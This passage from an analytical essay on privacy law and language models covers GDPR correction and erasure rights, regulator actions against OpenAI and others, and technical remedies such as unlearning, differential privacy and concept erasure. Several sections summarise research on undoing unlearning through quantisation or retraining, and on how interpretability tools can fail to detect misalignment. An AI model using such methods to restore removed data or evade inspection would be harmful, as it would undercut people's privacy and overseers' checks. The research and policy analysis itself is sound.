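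The weights probably never held a statement that Holmen was a murderer. The model may have learned a few true details about him and invented the rest, as models tend to do with people who rarely appear in their training data. If so, there is no false record to erase, and removing the true details might make the model more likely to invent things.

OpenAI could fine-tune the model on Holmen's real biography, but that would put more personal data about a private man into the weights. It would usually be better to fine-tune the model to say that it doesn't know who he is. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this is possible in principle, since strengthening one internal signal made a model decline questions about unfamiliar names. The right to rectification would then require changing how the model behaves when it lacks information, which is very different from correcting a database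 entry.

### Whether blocking a name is a correction

The fullest official answer comes from Canada, where the federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), describes how OpenAI handles correction requests. The person submits the relevant chats and enough detail to show that the information is wrong. OpenAI may then try to fine-tune the model. If that is not technically possible, it adds the person's name or another verified detail to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from displaying that detail or answering questions about it.

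The four authorities accepted that blocking might be the only viable alternative to correction, because ChatGPT does not draw its answers from a database of facts. They still found that OpenAI had not given people a proper way to correct their data in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One reason was that OpenAI does nothing when it cannot verify that the information is about the person asking. It gave the authorities no figures on how often that happens.

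OpenAI then described several newer measures:

- a filter that detects and masks private information in training data
- a way to make ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction
- the ability to block a single detail about a public figure while leaving accurate ones available

The federal office concluded that these measures and the older ones gave people an adequate way to correct information in ChatGPT's outputs. It considered this part of the complaint conditionally resolved, on the understanding that OpenAI would keep working on better solutions. Quebec's authority only took note of the measures, because it decides disputes about corrections case by case. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to explain better how people can challenge the information it gives them, and to send the regulators quarterly progress reports.

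The federal office's conclusion is based on Canadian law and does not bind any European authority. Under the GDPR, a block looks more like restriction of processing, a separate right in Article 18, than rectification. Under restriction, the controller keeps the data but mostly stops using it, for example while it checks whether the data is accurate. If blocking counted as full rectification, the right to restriction would be largely redundant.

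There is still a good argument that blocking can be enough. The GDPR's accuracy principle requires "every reasonable" step, and the harm to Holmen comes from people reading, falsely, that he is a murderer. A private person in his position may be happy for ChatGPT to say nothing about him. But an architect called Jane Smith who needs clients to find her would lose the true information along with the false, and so might every other Jane Smith. A web search would usually be a better remedy for her, though it would only replace the model's mistake with whatever is on the web. The option to block a single detail would have suited Schrems, who wanted ChatGPT to stop giving a wrong date.

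Neither remedy binds people who run a published model themselves, so the case for requiring a change to the weights is much stronger for open-weight models.

### Erasure and objection

OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it cannot currently remove a person's data from a trained model. Each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones, and OpenAI keeps no record of which text changed which weight. When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI instead blocks their verified details from ChatGPT's outputs and filters them out of future training runs.

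OpenAI also argued that models do not store copies of their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the extraction research. Its point about removal is more persuasive, because a developer can know that a detail is in the weights but be unable to remove it without affecting the rest of the model. Whether unlearning methods can solve this is a separate technical question.

The right to erasure in Article 17 has an exception for freedom of expression and information, so a politician can't have every unwelcome fact removed. OpenAI applies a similar limit to public figures, and generally treats someone as one if they have a significant online presence, usually a Wikipedia page. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners did not get enough evidence to judge whether this works well. The Decoder reported that OpenAI warned people on its request form that submitting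 it did not guarantee removal from ChatGPT's outputs.

The right to object under Article 21 seems to concern future processing, and OpenAI has treated it that way. In the Dutch case, it agreed to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. This filter is useful because developers replace their models often, so it will eventually protect the person if the old model goes out of use. It does not remove the person's data from copies of the old weights that others have downloaded.

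A successful objection could also apply to the existing model. If the model's weights contain the person's data, storing the weights is also processing, and Article 17 requires the controller to erase the data after an objection unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. Article 11 might not excuse the developer from considering the objection, since it does not suspend the right to object under Article 21. The developer would have to argue that keeping a useful model intact outweighs the person's interests. It could probably do so for a correct job title, but less easily for a medical history.

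The EDPB suggests that developers could let people report that a model has reproduced their data and which prompts caused it, so that the developer can repeat the result and assess whether unlearning would help. It also mentions techniques applied after training to remove or suppress personal data. It presents these measures mainly as extra safeguards that can help a developer pass the balancing test, and says only that some may be legally required in particular cases, which is weaker than a general duty to edit weights on request.

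### When the training was unlawful

A regulator can act without waiting for individual requests. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB considered what happens to a model if its developer had no valid legal basis for training on personal data. The answer depends on whether the model still contains such data and who is using it:

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and its developer uses it | An order to delete the data would also stop the developer from using it in the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. |
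| The model contains personal data and another organisation uses it | That organisation must justify its own processing and make an appropriate check that the model was not the product of unlawful training. |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR still covers the prompts that users enter. |

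An organisation that uses someone else's model should check where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. The depth of the check depends on the risks to the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

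This check is less demanding than it sounds. Regulators have made very few formal findings about how language models are trained, so a customer who looks for one will usually find none. The customer also can't easily inspect the training data.

The rule about anonymous models could reward a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. To limit this, the EDPB requires the developer to prove that the model is anonymous and lets regulators still punish the unlawful training. In a presentation, the EDPB's secretariat (2025) stresses that "the bar is high" for proving anonymity.

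If a model contains unlawfully processed data, regulators can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, taking into account the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. Retraining the model may be enough to avoid deletion.

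This is the clearest official support for the fourth premise, because the EDPB says regulators can order the erasure of the model itself. But the proportionality test makes deletion of a frontier model unlikely. Millions of people may use the model, and the unlawfully processed data may be a tiny part of its training data.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further against ChatGPT than any other European regulator. On 20 March 2023, a bug let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, with conditions. OpenAI had to give people an effective way to have their data corrected or erased, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025). It also had to explain its training to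 people who did not use ChatGPT, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, introduce age checks and run an information campaign.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with prompting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system within weeks. These changed the service and what OpenAI would train on in future, but not the weights of the model that Italians went back to using.

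In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT, had informed people poorly, had no age checks at first, had not notified the Garante of a data breach and had not run an earlier information campaign as ordered. It did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training or whether ChatGPT's false statements breached the accuracy principle. Those are the two issues most relevant to what a model may contain, but the Garante considered them continuing matters for Ireland's regulator.

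On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. The court did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

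*Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the decision may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The Irish regulator's jurisdiction depends on OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which did not exist at launch, so the regulator may have no power over conduct that had already ended. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an office in one member state shortly before a fine, all the other authorities could lose jurisdiction over their cases. The court followed the wording of the EDPB's opinion closely, but this consequence is a good reason for the CJEU to settle the question.

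In early 2025 the Garante also restricted two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot from processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). The order limited the service in Italy but did not require anyone to change or delete a model.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained some results by agreement. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. That agreement covered training data, and no regulator in these Italian or Irish cases ordered a company to alter a model's weights.

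### Deleting algorithms in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it resembles disgorgement, an order to hand over unlawful profits. Three settlements show how it works.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, certain numerical descriptions of users' faces, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

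In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled FTC allegations that it had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The settlement required WW to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using unreliable facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, which led staff to confront innocent customers. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and to tell others who had received them to do the same.

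The FTC did not have to show that any of these models contained personal data. The Everalbum and Kurbo orders covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data at issue, so the companies would have had to delete them even if nobody could extract anything about a user from them. In this respect the American remedy is broader than the European one, which does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model.

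That breadth would be a problem for a large language model. A facial recognition system built from one app's photos depends heavily on those photos, so deleting the system removes most of what the company gained from its misconduct. A language model learns from trillions of words, and the phrase "in part" could require deleting the whole model because of a small collection of children's messages. A court might well find that excessive. The three companies settled, so these orders don't show how a judge would rule if a developer contested one.

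No public FTC order has required a company to delete a large language model. The agency is currently investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

### Where the remedies have reached

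The fourth premise holds on paper better than in practice. If weights contain personal data, the GDPR's rights apply to them and a regulator can order their deletion. The remedies people have actually obtained for language models work almost entirely on either side of the weights:

| What changed | Remedies so far |
|---|---|
| Outputs | OpenAI blocks names and single details, and can prompt ChatGPT to search the web |
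| Training data | OpenAI filters people's details from future runs, and X stopped using EU users' public posts for Grok |
| Weights of specialised models | The FTC required deletion in the Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid settlements |
| Weights of large language models | OpenAI may fine-tune a model to correct an error, but no known regulatory order has required a change or deletion |

The gap in the last row is partly due to slow procedures, since Ireland has not yet decided either of noyb's complaints. It also reflects what regulators believe is possible. The Canadian federal office accepted blocking because of the technical challenges OpenAI described, and the EDPB makes feasibility part of its proportionality test. If developers could easily remove one person's details without damaging the rest of the model, they would find it much harder to justify leaving those details in the weights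 and only filtering the outputs.

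## Whether a model can be made not to represent something

The fifth premise is that developers can comply with any duties the law imposes on a model's internal information. This depends on what they have to remove. A developer can usually keep a private person's phone number out of its next model, and can make the number harder to extract from an existing one. But no known method stops a capable model from inferring that a user is probably Muslim without also removing much of the model's information about Islam, names and food.

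### Data, knowledge and output

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for different things. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing what a model outputs. A regulator who wants a model to "forget" Jane Smith's depression could mean any of the following:

- The developer trains the model without the posts about her depression.
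- The model can no longer work out that she has depression.
- The chatbot never tells anyone that she has depression.

Achieving one does not guarantee the others. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer that retrains a model without one person's data. When a user then gives the model that person's address and demographic details, it correctly infers their state of health from what it learned about similar people. Conversely, a filter can keep Jane's depression out of every answer even though the posts about it still influence the weights.

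Developers can search and edit training data much as they would a database, but they still have to decide what counts as Jane's data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos with that person in the background. The same problem arises with text, because Jane's aunt may have referred to her only as "my niece". Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and advise policymakers to judge developers by whether they make a reasonable effort.

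### Filtering the training data

The best recent evidence on filtering comes from research on dangerous knowledge rather than personal data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The stricter version skipped the check and discarded 8.4% of documents from the main training stage.

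The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. However, the filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

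Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge more precisely, by hiding individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text could match its performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the unfiltered model needing about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model that never saw the medical words scored around chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones.

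Filtering unwanted material out of training data depends on labelling it accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was on target. The paper explores an alternative in which training steers unwanted knowledge into a set of weights that the developer can later delete. The effects of some mislabelled text also end up in those weights. This method could suit a single topic such as virology, but a developer could hardly set aside separate weights for everyone who might ask for their data to be deleted.

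Filtering out one person is in some ways easier than filtering out a whole subject, because the developer can search for a name or phone number. Removing duplicates also helps, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. But removing duplicates protects people unevenly, because it does nothing for someone whose number appears on a single page, and software that removes only exact copies leaves in a hundred differently worded articles about the same politician.

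Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tested this with email addresses. After removing some addresses and retraining the model, the researchers could extract others that they couldn't before. Adding more personal information to the training data also put existing addresses at greater risk of extraction. A developer that grants Jane's request should therefore repeat its extraction tests for other people too.

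### Differential privacy

Instead of finding and deleting personal details, a developer can limit how much any single record influences the model. Differential privacy makes this precise by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. If M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private when, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

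Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could have any effect and the model would learn nothing. The usual training method calculates the adjustment that each example would make to the weights, caps its size, sums the adjustments for a large batch and adds random noise.

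*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2, so one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e², or about 7.4, and its δ allows a further increase of about one in nine billion. Suppose a model trained without Jane's web page would give her phone number once in ten million answers. Training on the page could raise that to at most about 7.4 in ten million, which is still negligible.

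The guarantee is much weaker for details that are easy to guess. If a model would give Jane's work email address 29% of the time without her page, the same inequality allows that figure to rise to at most about 90% with it. The real change would probably be far smaller.

VaultGemma's guarantee also covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If a document appears more than once, each copy counts separately, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. The standard way to extend the guarantee to seven copies multiplies ε by seven, which raises the limit on the change in probability from a factor of 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The guarantee weakens in the same way for someone mentioned on many different pages, so the formal guarantee gives that person almost no protection.

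The practical results were better than this worst case. In an extraction test on about a million samples of training text, Google detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), shows how many of the factual claims in each model's writing were correct.

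| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible next event | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in writing about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. But the large drop on trivia is unsurprising, because obscure facts and private phone numbers both appear in very few records, and a method that limits the influence of individual records suppresses both.

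Differential privacy is not meant to stop a model from learning general patterns, and it doesn't. Many documents connect morning sickness with pregnancy, so removing any one of them makes almost no difference. A model trained with differential privacy could still estimate that Anna is pregnant from what she writes about coffee and wine. The EDPB compares a model trained with someone's data to one trained without it, and here both would support that conclusion about equally well. The method protects people whose details appear in a few training records, but it does not protect users from what the finished model infers about them.

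### Unlearning an existing model

The only certain way to remove a record's influence from a finished model is to train a new model without that record. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is usually too expensive for large models. Some cheaper methods give the same guarantee by organising the original training so that a deletion affects only part of the model. Developers have to set this up before training, so they can't use these methods on a model they have already trained in the normal way.

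Other methods change the existing weights and aim for a model similar to a retrained one. Bogen and colleagues found that nearly all the methods with a mathematical proof of similarity were for simpler systems such as classifiers. For language models, researchers more often continue training with two goals, which a typical version combines in one quantity to minimise:

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

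The number λ sets the weight given to forgetting. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted text while preserving them on other text. Both methods need much less compute than retraining, but using them does not prove that the information is gone.

One way to test them is quantisation, a common form of compression that stores each weight less precisely. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the compressed model stores only one decimal place. Both values become 0.5, so the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that quantisation can bring back behaviour close to the original model's because many unlearning methods change the weights only slightly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that quantisation tends to weaken the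 forgetting more than the model's general usefulness.

Newer methods resist this better, though not always completely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method on a model that was supposed to forget a set of news articles. After 4-bit quantisation, the model's score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and its score for knowing their contents from 19.4 to 28.8. In the same test with books, neither score rose.

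Further training is a harder test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that most unlearning methods change the strongest patterns in a model's activations and leave weaker ones almost untouched. Brief further training easily reverses these changes. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge after unlearning with RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as teaching it to a model that had never seen the medical words.

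A model can appear to have forgotten material and still fail this test. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that scored 0.01 for leakage in one experiment, as rated by an AI judge, while seven other methods scored 0.6 to 1.8. When the researchers then trained the model on the forgotten material for one pass, both BLADE and a leading rival did worse. This does not prove that the information was still there, because any model learns from text it is trained on. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore recommends giving the same extra training to a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model learns the material faster, it probably retained some of it.

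Unlearning is improving, and it can now survive quantisation. After unlearning with the method in *RepSelect* (2026), neither quantisation nor further training on other text restored more than 0.1 points of the model's score on hazardous biology. Training on closely related material remained the strongest attack.

These tests matter most for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and train them further. A provider that keeps its weights private can prevent outsiders from doing this. But it may still quantise the model to save money, so it should test the compressed version its customers use as well as the original.

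*FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that a rapid series of deletion requests can damage a model far beyond the data in question, and that someone could send such requests deliberately to make it useless. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) examines another risk, attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning to infer or reconstruct the deleted data. If a developer published both versions of an open-weight model, Jane's deletion request might help a stranger find the information she wanted to hide.

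### Output filters

The simplest output filter is a blocklist of exact names and numbers. It takes little computation and works immediately, but it misses misspellings, translations and descriptions such as "the architect who lives above the bakery". A second language model can catch descriptions and distinguish between people with the same name, but it also makes mistakes and adds computation to every answer.

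Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter often has to keep the information it suppresses. To block a false claim about Jane, the provider needs some record of her name and the claim. A list of these records may be more sensitive than anything in the weights, because it is readable and names only people who wanted something hidden.

Filters also don't prevent a model from silently changing an answer, as it did with Anna's meal plan. The provider would have to look at the model's activations to detect the estimate behind the change.

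### Erasing a trait from the activations

Concept erasure acts on a model's activations while it is running, so it is the most direct way to address an inference the model makes but does not state. The best-known method, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), removes the information that a linear classifier could use to recover a trait from a weighted sum of the activations.

LEACE relies on a simple mathematical fact. A linear classifier can do no better than one that ignores the activations, under the usual ways of measuring error in training, if and only if the average activations are the same for every group:

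E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0]

Here X stands for the activations and Z for the trait. For example, Z = 1 could mean that the user is Muslim. LEACE needs examples from both groups to find the directions in which their average activations differ. It then removes those directions while changing the activations as little as possible. To apply LEACE to a whole language model, developers have to repeat this at every layer, because later layers could otherwise calculate the trait again.

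Some traits can be erased with little loss of performance. LEACE erased gender from an older language model's representations of short biographies. A simple classifier could then do no better than guess the person's gender, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, did much more damage. It raised the prediction error of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions made no difference. A model relies heavily on grammar to predict the next word, so it can't write well without representing grammar.

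A model can still represent a trait when its activations have the same average for people with and without that trait. Suppose an activation is always 0 for users who are not Muslim, and is either −1 or +1, equally often, for users who are. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give the activation no weight. But checking whether the activation differs from 0 would identify every Muslim user. A language model can apply this kind of rule because its layers are not limited to simple sums.

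The LEACE researchers suspected that no practical method could block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. After its erasure, three kinds of nonlinear probe identified the gender behind a biography with 54% to 57% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at identifying profession stayed between 73% and 75%. But in another dataset, one probe still beat the equivalent baseline by about seven percentage points. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows how to guarantee perfect erasure in certain conditions, but its method requires knowing how the representations are distributed, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

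A more basic difficulty arises when the trait is linked to something the model needs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved this for traits and tasks that each have two possible values. Suppose a chatbot should know whether a user is fasting for Ramadan, so that it can plan meals around the fast. Suppose also that 80% of its Muslim users and 2% of its other users are fasting. Take any linear score that tracks fasting and reveals nothing more about religion. Its averages must satisfy:

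difference between religious groups = 0.78 × difference between people who fast and people who don't

LEACE forces the left side to zero, so the right side must also be zero, and the score can no longer separate people who fast from people who don't. If the chatbot keeps a useful linear signal for fasting, that signal must reveal something about religion among people who fast, among those who don't, or both.

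He and colleagues tested their result on images, including chest X-rays, where they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving signs of a collapsed lung. After LEACE, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The proof does not depend on the type of data, so it also applies to text. Their alternative method removes only what the activations reveal about the trait beyond what the task itself reveals. With this method, the chatbot could still infer that someone who is fasting is probably Muslim, but other linear clues to religion would be removed. This is more realistic, although it would not hide religion completely.

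### Deleting every statement of religion

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to delete every statement of a user's religion from its training data. The developer finds and deletes them all, including every "I'm Muslim" in a post or chat, and trains a new model from scratch. Mehmet Yılmaz then opens an account and asks when the sun will set during Ramadan so he can plan his evening meals.

A person's name can be a clue to their religion. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models the names and localities of Lebanese voters and asked them to choose among seven religious sects. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 66.5% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names are less distinctive. The voter file is not readily available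 online, so the model was probably not recalling individual voters. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), reports 86.4% accuracy for Shia voters, whose names often include markers such as Hussein and Ali.

The deletion order would leave this ability largely intact, because novels, newspapers and encyclopedias are not user statements and would still show which names are common in which communities. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a comparison in which large language models guessed nationality much better than specialised name classifiers, because of the world knowledge they had gained in training.

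Mehmet's question adds to what his name suggests. Say that 5% of the chatbot's users are Muslim, so the odds that a random user is Muslim are 1 to 19. Say also that names like his are ten times as common among Muslim users as among others, and that questions about sunset during Ramadan are twenty times as common. If the two clues are independent, the odds become:

1 × 10 × 20 to 19 = 200 to 19, or about 91%

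A request for halal recipes or for time off at Eid would raise the probability further. The numbers are invented, and real clues overlap, but the model could make this inference without having read any user's statement of their religion.

The regulator could widen the order to cover text that links names, holidays or food with Islam. The model would then be worse at tasks Muslim users need it for, such as planning meals around a fast, and at explaining the news, translating novels and advising someone who has invited a Muslim colleague to dinner. Rathi and Radford's results suggest how large the loss could be. After they filtered out medical words, an AI judge rated their model's answers to health questions about ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model.

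Even filtering the training data might not prevent recognition. In Rathi and Radford's filtered models, a probe could still distinguish medical words from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model, although it had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest the models were separating familiar from unfamiliar text. A model trained on no text about Islam might likewise react in a recognisable way to questions about it, without representing what they meant. And if the chatbot can search the web, one page about Ramadan could supply the missing connection, as the passages in O'Brien and colleagues' prompts did.

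### Particular facts and general abilities

The result depends on whether a conclusion rests on a few identifiable records or on general knowledge:

| Information | Where a model learns it | Would deleting it and retraining work? | What else would the model lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's phone number | One or two pages | Yes, apart from rare lucky guesses | Almost nothing |
| Jane's depression | A few posts, some of which may not name her | Probably, if the developer finds them all | Very little |
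| A prime minister's birthplace | Thousands of documents | Only with very broad deletion | Much of what it knows about the prime minister |
| That a new user is probably Muslim | Text about names, festivals, food and faith | No, unless the deletion covers most of that text | Knowledge that many users need |

Jane's depression could still move into the last category. If she describes her sleep and mood to a chatbot, it may infer from general medical knowledge that she is depressed, even though the developer has removed every post about her.

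This division fits surprisingly well with the EDPB's comparison of models trained with and without a person's data. Deleting the data and retraining produces the model trained without it, which loses the conclusions that depend on that person's data but keeps those that rest on general knowledge. The fifth premise is therefore reasonably strong for facts about people in the training data, at least when a developer trains its next model. It is weak for a duty not to represent a user's religion, health or politics at all, because the model can infer these from the conversation.

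## What limits on representation would do to oversight

Lawmakers could forbid chatbots from representing their users' religion, even though no known method reliably removes such representations from a capable model. Checking whether developers obeyed would require largely the same tools that safety researchers use to supervise AI systems. Such a rule might give supervisors better access to models, but might also make some of their work unlawful.

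### Inspecting a model for one trait

To check whether a commercial chatbot represents its users' religion, a data protection authority would need the model's weights, or at least a way to record activations on the developer's servers. It can probably get this access, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for their tasks and inspect a company's data processing equipment.

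The authority also needs conversations from people whose religion it knows, to train and test a probe. Data about religion is special category data, so the authority would have to gather sensitive facts about many people to check that a company was not inferring such facts. Invented conversations would avoid this, but Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on obvious hints did badly on natural chats. A probe also works only on the kind of activations it was trained on, so each new model would probably need new probes.

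A positive probe result would be hard to interpret. Activations preserve the prompt, so every capable model would violate a rule against any detectable trace of religion. Lawmakers would have to set a threshold, perhaps based on how much better the probe does than a prediction from the wording alone, and no regulator has proposed one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists turning this kind of research into policy tools among the field's unsolved problems.

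A negative result would show only that this tool did not detect the trait. The erasure experiments showed that a simple classifier can miss a trait that a more complex one detects. Researchers looking for misalignment (goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend) have the same difficulty. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that studying a model's internals can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

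Even with a perfect tool, an authority that checked only a sample of conversations could not rule out forbidden estimates in the rest. If a model forms such an estimate in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After finding none in 300 conversations, the authority could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%. For a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, that would still allow forbidden estimates in up to about 100,000 conversations a day.

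With newer tools, an inspector might not have to choose a trait in advance. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model turns an activation into a short written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such tools for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and the descriptions revealed user traits such as gender and occupation.

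The descriptions also made false claims about the input at a substantial rate. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. But Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. If a description of Mehmet Yılmaz's chat mentioned Islam, an inspector would have a reason to investigate, but not proof of a breach.

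A complete inventory of a model's contents also looks unlikely in the near future. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

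Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that the difficulty is permanent because models compute with numbers, and any translation of those numbers into words loses something. A safeguard that depends on reading a model can therefore never be completely sound. Mickens recommends adding controls that work whatever the model represents, such as tracking which parts of a computer system the model's output may influence. The same approach would suit privacy. A provider can show that no data flows from its chatbot to its advertising system much more easily than it can show that the chatbot has no estimate of a user's religion.

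### Testing the answers instead

The authority could avoid most of these difficulties by sending the same questions from pairs of invented accounts that differ only in a name or a hint. For instance, Mehmet Yılmaz and Jan de Vries could both ask what salary to request for the same job. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the authority would repeat each question many times and compare the averages. This test requires neither the model's weights nor any real person's data. A judge can also easily understand a finding that one user's suggested salary was €3,000 lower.

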